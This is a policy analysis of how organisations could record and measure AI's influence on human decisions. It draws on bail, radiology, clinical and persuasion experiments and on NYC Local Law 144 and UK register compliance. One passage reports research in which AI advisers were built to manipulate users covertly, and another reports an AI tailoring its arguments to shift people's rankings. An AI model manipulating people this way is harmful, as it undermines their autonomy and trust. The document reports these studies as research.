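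| 2 | AI summarized, ranked, scored or recommended, and the applicant got what she asked for | 6,000 | Tier 1 fields, any rank or score, and whether the caseworker opened the original documents | As long as the case file |
| 3 | AI did any of these and the office refused the application, the software removed it, or the caseworker departed from the AI output | 2,000 | Tier 2 fields, any prior judgment, what the caseworker changed, the other evidence she used, and her reasons | As long as the case file |

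The case system can assign the tier itself because it records which tool ran and how the case ended, so nobody has to estimate how much the AI mattered. When the filter removes an application, the system saves the score and the cut-off and notes that no person reviewed the case. It also saves each version of the queue. A complaint or appeal moves a case to tier 3 and stops the office from deleting the case's log. By then the caseworker can't honestly reconstruct her reasoning, but the AI output will still be in the log.

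If the extra question in tier 2 takes 15 seconds and the notes in tier 3 take five minutes, caseworkers would spend about 190 hours a year on records. Writing tier 3 notes for all 10,000 cases would take more than 830 hours. The policy makes refusing an application slower than granting one, which could influence a tired caseworker, but the effect should be small if she already has to write reasons for the refusal letter.

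The office also checks a random 200 of the 8,000 cases in tiers 1 and 2, comparing what the AI produced with the original documents. At 20 minutes each, that takes another 67 hours. If the AI made serious mistakes in 2% of the 8,000 cases, the sample would have about a 98% chance of including at least one. If it made them in only eight cases, the chance would be about 18%.

Sampling will therefore miss most rare faults, and the office may learn of one only when an applicant complains. Suppose a complaint reveals that the tool skips handwritten letters. The office still has the summaries and document lists for every case in tiers 2 and 3, so it can find the other files with handwritten letters and reopen the decisions made without them.

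## Whether anyone can tell how much AI contributed

If a housing office learns that its AI tool has been skipping handwritten letters, it can use its logs to find the files that contain such letters. Contribution tests depend on which applicants would have received a different decision if the caseworker had worked without the tool, and the office can't determine that from its logs.

AI's contribution to the outcome of a case is the difference between the decision the caseworker made with the AI output and the one she would have made without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, write these decisions as D(1) and D(0), respectively. If 1 means refusing an application and 0 means approving it, the AI caused a refusal when D(1) is 1 and D(0) is 0. It prevented a refusal when D(1) is 0 and D(0) is 1, and it did not change the decision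 when the two are equal.

A caseworker normally decides an application once, so the office observes only one of these values. If she saw the AI's recommendation, the office doesn't observe D(0), the decision she would have made without it. Asking her to decide again without the recommendation won't supply that value, because she can't forget what she read.

This definition covers only outcomes. If an official would have refused an application anyway, the AI contributed nothing, even if she copied its reasons into the refusal letter. The applicant may still want to know where those reasons came from, so an office may have reason to record AI help that didn't change the result. But a test that requires an effect on the outcome can be applied only by comparing the actual decision with the one she would have made without AI.

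### One hundred decisions

Suppose an AI tool answers yes or no in 100 cases. Reviewers who work alone match its answers in 85 cases, and comparable reviewers who see its answers match them in 93. Assume the second group would also have matched 85 if they had worked alone.

At least eight decisions changed, because the number of matches rose by eight. More may have changed, since some reviewers might have moved away from the tool's answer after seeing it. At most, 22 could have changed. Working alone, the reviewers would have differed from the tool in 15 cases. If they switched toward it in all 15, seven other decisions must have switched away from it to leave 93 matches.

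| | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Switched toward the AI | 8 | 15 |
| Switched away from the AI | 0 | 7 |
| Matched the AI either way | 85 | 78 |
| Differed from the AI either way | 7 | 0 |
| Total changed | 8 | 22 |

A test based on agreement flags all 93 matches. If reviewers switched only toward the AI, eight of those decisions changed and the other 85 would have come out the same. At the other extreme, 15 of the flagged decisions changed and 78 did not, and the test misses the seven that moved away from the AI. This arithmetic supports the US Chamber of Commerce's objection to Colorado's presumption, which has agreement as one of its conditions.

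A log of overrides can be even worse. It would list the seven cases in which the reviewer departed from the AI, but if all the switches were toward the AI, it would miss all eight decisions that changed.

The totals also don't show which decisions changed. If the AI persuaded the reviewer, the file contains the same two matching answers as if she had already agreed. Without a record of her prior judgment, nobody can pick the eight changed decisions out of the 93.

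### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured this kind of influence on real decisions. At a person's first hearing after arrest, the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which needs no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool much simpler than a language model, uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for one of the two options.

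The researchers gave the judge the assessment in some cases and withheld it in others. A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, which made the allocation essentially random, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes also heard from the defense attorney about the defendant's job and family.

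Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 659 of the 943 cases without the assessment (69.9%) and in 716 of the 948 cases with it (75.5%). The difference is 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Most of the agreement would therefore have happened without the assessment. If the assessment only moved the judge toward its recommendation, it changed a little over 50 of the 716 matching decisions. It changed more decisions than that if it also moved some away from its recommendation. The overall match rates alone are consistent with changes in up to 55% of cases.

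The tool seems to have influenced the judge more when its recommendation was harsh. When it recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. When it recommended a signature bond, the judge chose one in 85% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 89% after seeing it.

Seeing the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. An office whose error rate has stayed the same can't conclude that a tool has no influence, because a tool can change decisions without improving them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk, 2026) reports an experiment with a similar pattern. AI recommendations made participants more willing to say yes but did not significantly change their overall accuracy.

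Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the wider research and concludes that AI aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A modest average effect is reassuring about courts as a whole, but some people may still have had to pay bail because of a score. The Dane County trial shows that there probably were such people, but it doesn't identify them.

A statistical model might narrow the search for decisions that AI changed. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from another randomized trial of the same assessment, in Utah, where the researchers observed all the information available to the judges, which makes a model of how judges decide more credible. But such a model estimates how judges tend to treat similar cases, which is weaker evidence than knowing what a particular judge would have done in a particular case.

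### Clinicians with and without AI

Researchers can get closer to observing a person's decisions both with and without AI in a laboratory, because they can ask the same person to judge the same case twice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimate the probability of disease, sometimes with an AI prediction and sometimes without.

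The study combined three designs. In the largest, each radiologist read some patients with AI and different patients without it. In another, 33 radiologists read each of 60 patients with and without AI, with at least two weeks between readings to let them forget the AI's earlier answer. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without AI and then with it.

When radiologists saw the AI's prediction, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's narrowed by 18.3%. Their average accuracy, which the researchers judged against a panel of five experts, did not improve, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The AI's predictions improved readings when the AI was confident that disease was absent and worsened them when it was unsure, and these effects roughly canceled out. Readings with AI also took 4% longer.

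Even having a radiologist read each scan twice, once with AI and once without, doesn't fully show whether the AI changed the decision. A radiologist who reads the same X-ray twice without AI may give two different answers, so a change between readings isn't always due to the AI. And no hospital could have every scan read twice, two weeks apart, just to complete its records.

Another way to measure influence is to give people wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were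 82.3% and 45.5%.

Those results are strong evidence that advice can sway professionals, but a real tool may be wrong much less often. They also don't show that an office can tell from a person's experience how much AI influenced them. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a secondary analysis of 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray study, found that their characteristics did not reliably predict how AI would affect them, as Agarwal and colleagues report.

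Hospital records are much harder to interpret than experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 scans that nearly 400 radiologists read for blood clots in the lung as a hospital system introduced an AI tool. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the tool was reliable, or they may have stopped questioning it. Either would raise the agreement rate, so we can't tell from the rate which happened.

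Some trials find no sign of influence. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers tested whether an algorithm could tell which physicians' notes were written with the chatbot's help. The algorithm did little better than chance, and the two groups' notes did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot. It doesn't rule out changes in individual cases, which could offset each other if the chatbot prompted an extra test for one patient and made a test seem unnecessary for another.

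### What people say about their own reliance

If people knew how much AI had influenced them, an office could ask them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *First Impressions* with 278 people who rated products on a five-point scale. Each participant saw a product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some actual reviews, in either order. They gave a new rating at each stage, so the researchers could measure how much each source changed it.

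The AI summary moved ratings by an average of 0.64 points in the direction it favored, with an effect of about 0.9 points when people saw it before the reviews and about 0.4 when they saw it afterwards. Yet participants said the reviews were more helpful than the summary, and often underestimated the summary's influence. They were choosing things like a camera or a dog leash for a friend, so the size of the effect may not be the same for housing decisions. But a caseworker who reads a summary and then the full file could also underestimate the summary's influence, and honestly say that she relied on the file.

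People's reports still have some value, though. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. When it tailored its arguments to a participant's background and values, the share of people who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%.

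Those participants said the AI had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more correct or trustworthy, so asking staff whether they trust a tool would not have revealed the effect. The recommendation and its supporting evidence were the same with or without tailoring, so a log that saved only the recommendation would not have shown the difference either.

People seem to be worse at noticing an AI's influence when it is hidden. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), researchers built two AI advisers to manipulate users. In financial scenarios, 87% of participants found one helpful and 79% the other, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. Only 13% and 29% mentioned signs of a hidden motive, but the researchers did not ask about one directly.

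An AI's influence is also easy to miss when it consists of many small choices. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), participants used a tool that showed which parts of a joint task the AI had shaped. Several were surprised by how much the AI had decided without being asked. One participant was happy with the final result but realized that the AI had decided many of the details.

People can even misjudge how often they would use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use it for 33% of tasks, but the actual rate of use was 47%. For easy tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. An event log avoids this problem because it records use directly.

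A log cannot show whether a caseworker is right about what she would have done alone. She might overlook the possibility that she would not have decided yet. Across five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy helped, but they still withheld answers far less often than they did without AI. Without AI, a caseworker in a housing office might have called the applicant and asked for another document. If the AI has made her more confident, she may sincerely say that she would have refused the application anyway.

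### Writing down a judgment first

If a caseworker records her own judgment before seeing the AI output, she does not have to remember or guess later how much the AI contributed. If she changes her answer after seeing the output, the office has strong evidence that the output changed the result.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an emergency medicine experiment, shows how much the timing of an answer can reveal about AI's contribution. Participants decided whether a patient needed a blood transfusion, and an AI recommendation appeared partway through. When the recommendation was correct, participants gave 132 correct answers. They had already chosen 88 of these before the recommendation appeared. They switched to the correct answer after it appeared in 15 cases, and gave their first answer after seeing it in the other 29.

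A record of final answers would show 132 matches with the AI. Earlier answers show that the AI did not produce 88 of these, although it may have discouraged some people from changing their minds. It probably caused the 15 switches to its answer. Nobody can tell whether it produced the other 29, because those participants had not committed to an answer beforehand. Another 15 answers were changed to the wrong choice despite a correct recommendation, so changes toward the AI's answer can hide changes away from it.

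Recording a provisional judgment before seeing the AI's results adds little time if the person would have studied the whole case anyway. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, while eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individual times varied so widely that a study of this size could have missed a difference.

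Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found that clinicians took slightly longer to diagnose cases when they gave their opinion before a language model gave its own. Across 70 clinicians, written cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with the clinician first, a difference that could be chance. After the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the clinician-first average rose to 723 seconds, and the difference of 92 seconds, about 15%, was statistically significant.

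Requiring a prior judgment adds far more work when an office uses AI to avoid reading. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an assistant that checks court files against legal requirements and cites the relevant passages. It reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34% on requirements that involved long document searches. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* also found, in a pilot, that physicians who relied on AI summaries often finished faster without losing accuracy. Most of the time saved would be lost if reviewers had to make a prior judgment.

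The evidence on accuracy is mixed. The veterinary radiologists were 91% accurate overall when they saw the AI's result first and 90% accurate when they made a provisional diagnosis first. On the findings where experts agreed most, making a provisional diagnosis first helped when the AI was wrong (66% correct, compared with 62%) and hurt slightly when it was right (94%, compared with 96%). These differences are small, but *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same trade-off in other research, where people who decide first rely less on bad advice, but experts may also ignore good advice.

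In the trial with clinicians, overall scores were 85% with the AI first and 82% with the clinician first, not a significant difference. Both were higher than the 75% clinicians scored with conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Deciding first does not guarantee an unbiased decision. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that three methods of forcing people to think before accepting AI advice failed to reduce bias in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants.

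An office therefore shouldn't require prior judgments on the assumption that they improve decisions. They are mainly useful as evidence of the AI's influence, but recording a first answer also changes how people respond to the AI. The veterinary radiologists who committed first revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, 65 of them toward the AI. The AI seems to have had more influence on radiologists who saw its results from the start. When it flagged a finding, they reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had committed first. If a housing office required prior judgments in only some cases and used them to estimate the AI's influence in the others, its estimate would probably be too low.

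### Careless entries and echoes

A prior judgment is useful only if the person means it. A caseworker who knows she can revise her answer might type "refuse" after a glance and wait for the software. The only clinicians who departed from the instructions in Everett and colleagues' trial were six of the 43 asked to answer first. Some gave the AI the case description without their own answers. Six of 43 is a fairly high rate for volunteers in a study lasting about an hour.

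Some evidence suggests that pressure need not make first answers worse. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) examined whether people's worries about their image affect their use of AI advice. Participants in the treated group spent about as long on their first answers as the others and were about as accurate. But both groups gave a first answer, so the comparison can't show whether people try less hard when they know that AI advice is coming. A short experiment also can't show how carefully a caseworker will fill in the same box after a year.

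In the same study, treated participants followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, although they knew that the AI was right 85% of the time and their own replacement answers were right only about 25% of the time. If managers treat every switch toward the AI as a sign of weakness, caseworkers may keep a poor first answer to look independent.

An office can check for carelessness without reading every entry. The case system can record how long the caseworker had the file open before she entered her judgment. A supervisor can also have a colleague decide a small sample of the same applications without AI. If the caseworker's first judgments differ from the colleague's far more often than two colleagues normally differ, she may be guessing.

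The office also has to keep the caseworker's prior judgment away from the AI. In the trial with clinicians, those who answered first pasted their answers into the system before it gave its opinion. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list of diagnoses contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where the clinician went first, compared with 3% where the AI did. Some of the apparent agreement was probably the AI repeating the clinician. The simplest safeguard is to generate and save the AI output before the caseworker enters anything, and show it to her afterwards.

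Conversation logs are a poor substitute for a record of what someone answered before seeing the AI's analysis. Of the 43 clinicians who answered first, 14 had no further exchange with the AI after submitting the required text, but all 14 changed something in their answers after reading its analysis. An auditor who judged the AI's influence by conversation length would have missed these 14.

### When AI has already chosen what the person sees

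A prior judgment shows the influence of a recommendation only if the caseworker formed that judgment without other help from AI. Suppose she reads a one-page AI summary, writes "refuse", and then sees a recommendation to refuse. The log would correctly place her judgment before the recommendation, which would make her decision look independent. But the AI had already shaped her conclusion, because its summary left out the doctor's letter.

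This can happen without an obvious error. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) explains that a language model can alter, omit or add information when it summarizes a text, and can change how the subject is framed. A summary that opens with an applicant's missed rent payments and mentions her illness in the last line could include every fact in the file and still affect the decision. The US test of whether a clinician can check software's advice has the same weakness.

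The remedy is to record the caseworker's judgment after she has read the original file and before she sees any AI output. But reading the file first defeats the purpose of an AI summary. With an agent that searches several databases and chooses 12 documents out of 40, she would have to do the agent's work by hand.

A prior judgment can't show the filter's effect, because the caseworker never sees the applications the filter removed. For the queue, a prior judgment would show her view of each applicant but not how long the applicant waited.

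### Withholding the output at random

An office can measure how much AI influences its own decisions by hiding the AI output in a random sample of cases and comparing the results with those of the other cases, as researchers did in Dane County. Because the sample is random, the two groups should be similar except for whether the decision-maker saw the AI output. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that this is possible even where the law requires a human to make the final decision, since a human decides every case.

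Suppose the housing office's tool recommends refusal in 3,000 cases a year. The office hides the recommendation from caseworkers in 300 of them, chosen at random. Caseworkers refuse 240 of those (80%) and 2,430 of the 2,700 in which they see the recommendation (90%). Seeing the recommendation therefore raises the refusal rate by about 10 percentage points, or about 270 more refusals a year. The margin of error is roughly five points either way, so the true number is probably between 140 and 400.

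The office should still run the tool in the hidden cases and save the output. Otherwise it won't know which cases to compare, and it may not be able to find out later. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* reports that its ChatGPT answers from 2023 could no longer be reliably reproduced in May 2024. Given the same question about a patient, ChatGPT sometimes advised scheduling a stress test within two or three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department.

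Randomly withholding the AI's output also works where asking caseworkers for their judgment beforehand does not. The office can give caseworkers the full file without a summary in some cases, or let through a random sample of the applications that the filter would remove, without marking them. If caseworkers approve 12 of 200 in that sample, they would probably have approved about 6% of all the applications the filter removes. For the queue, the office could shuffle applicants with nearly equal scores and see whether those placed lower are less likely to get a home.

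One practical objection is that applicants in the hidden group lose any benefit the tool provides. That is hard to defend once an office has good evidence that the tool prevents serious mistakes, though before then nobody knows which group is better off. The comparison may also understate the tool's influence, because a caseworker who sees recommendations in nine cases out of ten may absorb the tool's standards and apply them in the tenth. In Benk's experiment, participants who received AI recommendations became more willing to say yes between the training and testing phases. To measure this drift, an office would need some caseworkers who rarely use the tool.

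The larger limitation is that the result is an average. In the housing example, the recommendation changed at least 270 of the 2,430 refusals, and could have changed as many as 540 if caseworkers also reacted against it in other cases. Ignoring sampling error, a refused applicant can learn that the AI changed between 11% and 22% of refusals like hers, but not whether it changed her own, unless the caseworker read her original file and wrote down a judgment before seeing any AI output.

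## How thresholds work in practice

An employer has to decide whether the law covers its hiring tool even if it can't tell how much the tool's scores influenced its decisions, and usually nobody checks its answer. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the best-studied example. It requires a covered employer to have an independent auditor test its hiring or promotion software every year for differences by sex and race. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool.

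These duties produce records about a tool, not individual applicants. But the audits have to be public, so researchers can count how many employers decided the law applied to them.

### A threshold that employers can adjust

The law covers tools that issue a "simplified output," such as a score, ranking or recommendation, if an employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making." The city's final rule, which accompanies the statute in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), gives that phrase three alternative meanings. The employer:

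- relies solely on the output, with no other factors considered;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human's decision.

Suppose the trucking company from Denver opens a New York office and rates dispatchers on four criteria. The AI score counts for 35%, experience for 25%, qualifications for 20% and the interview for 20%. The AI score has the most weight, so the company needs an audit. If the company then merges experience and qualifications into one "background" criterion worth 45%, the AI score no longer has the most weight. The company may then no longer need the audit, even though no candidate's total has changed.

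The rule is even harder to apply to a manager who reads a file and forms an overall impression. She assigns no weights, so the company has to guess how much each factor influenced her.

Early screening is a clearer case. In one of the city's examples, a tool that screens résumés and schedules interviews needs an audit even though a person makes the final choice. A hiring version of the housing office's filter would also be covered, because the employer would rely solely on its output for everyone it removes. A summary probably would not be covered, because it doesn't score, classify or rank anyone.

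While the city was drafting the rule, the research institute Data & Society objected that the draft appeared to cover only tools that entirely or predominantly replace human judgment. In its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the institute pointed out that the city council had also written "assist," and that employers don't typically use these tools for final decisions.

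### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices in the fall of 2023. The students searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
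| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came largely from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent only to applicants.

These figures don't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds nothing and can't tell whether anything should have been there. They list seven possible explanations, and the right-hand column shows how the law applies to each.

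| Why a student might find nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the tool is covered and is waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
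| It sends notices by email or post | Not for the notice, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has published the documents where few people would look | Possibly, since the rule calls for clear and conspicuous publication |

A missing notice isn't evidence that a tool is exempt either. The statute doesn't require an employer to tell anyone that it considers its tool exempt, or to record why. A provider that claims the EU AI Act's exemption for a listed high-risk use must at least document its reasoning.

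Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many of the 391 employers the law covers. The 18 published audits would mean a rate of 90% if it covered 20 employers, but 9% if it covered 200.

The researchers also had the nonprofit Consumer Reports write to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may all have been right, but the law provides no formal way to challenge their answers. Some employers had posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the rule also applies when an automated score carries more weight than any other factor. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

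A later search found more audits but had the same difficulty. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may only store applications, so the figures don't show how many audits are missing.

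The published audits may also be unrepresentative. An audit reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators often treat anything lower as a warning sign. In the audits Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below that, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

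Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a poor audit result doesn't violate it. But a rejected applicant could use that result in a discrimination lawsuit, so an employer with a bad audit may decide that a fine is a smaller risk than a lawsuit.

### The agency that enforces the law

New York State's comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. His December 2025 report called the enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

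The department had taken the 32 names from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains this in a footnote, but this way of choosing companies greatly limits what the comptroller's comparison can show. All 32 had already accepted, at least in practice, that they should publish something. The comparison shows that the department missed faults in published audits, but not how many employers wrongly decided that they were exempt. Because the names came from these lists, companies that published nothing also avoided this scrutiny.

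Hoodline (2026) reports that the department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools during the audit period. An applicant may not know that software scored her, and even someone who knew might not have reached the right office, because 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 line were misdirected. One test caller was told to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

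The commissioner at the time told the city council in June 2025 that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). This is a serious problem for a contribution test, because an investigator has to learn how a company's managers use a score to find out whether it had the most weight. That takes far more work than checking whether the company has the software.

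After the audit, the department agreed to improve its handling of complaints, consult the city's technology office and use interviews and demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. The department also said in its reply that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a department that waits for complaints would have little such evidence even if violations were common.

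Enforcement may now become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. The threshold will probably not change soon, since the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists no changes to the hiring-tool rules before July 2027. *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires the city to study how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. The study would be a good opportunity to ask employers who consider themselves exempt how they reached that conclusion.

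### What a register's total can show

Governments judge their own tools in much the same way, and their registers are growing. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard had 59 published records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, later reported 125. Tesseract Academy's undated *Algorithmic transparency corpus* has 136 records from 73 public bodies.

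More complete reporting almost certainly explains part of the tenfold rise in register entries in the year to May 2025. The government had made the register mandatory for central departments, and officials had pressed teams to submit entries. The official responsible for adoption told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit" their records. The total therefore depends on how much effort officials put into reporting as well as how many tools the government uses.

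The government also met its target of publishing records for all in-scope tools in departments by the end of 2025. That target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and it excluded the public bodies attached to them. A department could meet it while using a tool that it had never identified or had judged to be out of scope. As in New York, readers can't tell from the register whether a department never identified a tool, judged it out of scope, or has no such tool.

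Nobody has a complete list to compare with the register. Ian Murray, the technology minister, told Parliament in *Government Departments* (2026) that no single mandatory mechanism counts every AI tool in use. He said the government enforces the register partly through spending controls, under which a team requesting money for an in-scope tool must first commit to publishing a record. This should work well for large purchases, but it is less likely to catch an AI feature added in an update to software the office already has, because nobody needs to request a budget for it.

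Outsiders can sometimes find out part of what is missing from the register. In January 2025 someone asked the Department for Work and Pensions for a list of the AI tools it planned to add. The department refused to release what it held, citing an exemption for information intended for future publication. In September the ICO (2025) rejected that argument and ordered the department to disclose the list, except for entries already published. Outsiders can use such a list to spot delays, but it wouldn't include tools the department had judged out of scope.

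Canada's published impact assessments have the same limit, and the US federal inventory has a similar one. If the share of "high-impact" uses in an agency's inventory falls, the agency may have fewer of them, or it may have become stricter about what counts as the principal basis for a decision.

Auditors can find AI systems that a count leaves out. The New York State comptroller's earlier audit of state agencies found that the motor vehicles department exempted its facial recognition system from its own AI review, although state guidelines clearly define such systems as AI (BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*). The state's office for the aging wasn't sure whether the policy covered its AI companion device for older people. The facial recognition case is especially troubling because the department had more AI rules of its own than the other agencies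 in the audit.

In 2026, the comptroller raised a similar concern about New York City's own use of AI. City & State (2026) reports that the city had only partly carried out his 2023 recommendations and still relied on agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesperson replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools (Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026)). The increase is welcome, but it could reflect agencies using more tools rather than reporting a larger share of them.

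### How good the records are

A broader threshold would produce more records, but they might not be useful. In the Cornell study, some audits gave little detail, and employers left out a fifth of the impact ratios because the groups were too small. The city's rule allows this for groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but most of the omissions concerned Indigenous groups. One audit gave no results by race or ethnicity. None of the reports contained enough information to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

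Gerchick and colleagues found that some employers and auditors erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared while the researchers were still checking their data. A regulator investigating a rejection from last year might find only an audit of this year's results. A central archive would solve this cheaply, but the city doesn't appear to have one.

Independent auditors produced these documents, so their faults don't show how carefully a caseworker would fill in a form about her own decision. The survey by Chappidi and colleagues is the closest evidence, but it doesn't show whether staff write worse entries under a broad threshold than under a narrow one.

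Even imperfect records can change what an investigation finds. The comptroller's auditors could identify 17 potential problems only because the companies had published something to examine. Canada's immigration department didn't keep its Chinook working notes, so nobody can examine them.

The UK's Public Law Project argues more broadly in *Missing Pieces* that people can't scrutinize or challenge decisions about them because information on public bodies' use of AI is so hard to find. This is plausible, but it is hard to count the appeals people would have brought if they had known AI was used. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that the UK government evaluated in March 2026 how well its register's entries increase public understanding and trust. Readers could understand and trust every entry even if the register omitted half the tools, so this kind of evaluation does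 not measure whether the register is complete.

### What a broad threshold costs

The most obvious burden is staff time, which is why the housing office's illustrative policy required full notes only for refusals and similar cases. An employer under Local Law 144 must also pay an auditor every year for each covered tool.

A low threshold also burdens readers. The Cornell students clicked through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit, often without success. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. The rest included privacy notices, diversity statements and financial reports. If every employer that used a spelling checker had to publish a notice, job seekers would find it even harder to find the notices about tools that had scored them.

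Some organizations may give up a tool to avoid the duties. One employer told the researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Without an audit of both the tool and the managers' decisions, no one can know whether this protected applicants from a biased tool or deprived them of one that was fairer than the managers who replaced it.

For some employers, the largest cost is probably legal exposure. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty under Local Law 144 at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which generally lets a client keep legal advice from its opponents. The legal exposure comes mostly from publishing bad results. Requiring employers instead to keep a record and show it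 to a regulator on request would reduce that exposure, but applicants would then depend on the regulator to ask.

Official estimates of these costs are accurate only if the count of covered organizations is accurate. The ICO suspected that its figure of 1% for UK businesses making automated decisions was too low. Suppose there are 500,000 businesses and a rule costs each covered business £1,000. If 1% are covered, the total is £5 million. If 8% are covered but most of them don't realize it, full compliance would cost £40 million. An undercount would also understate the benefits, because the uncounted businesses make decisions about people who would gain from the rule.

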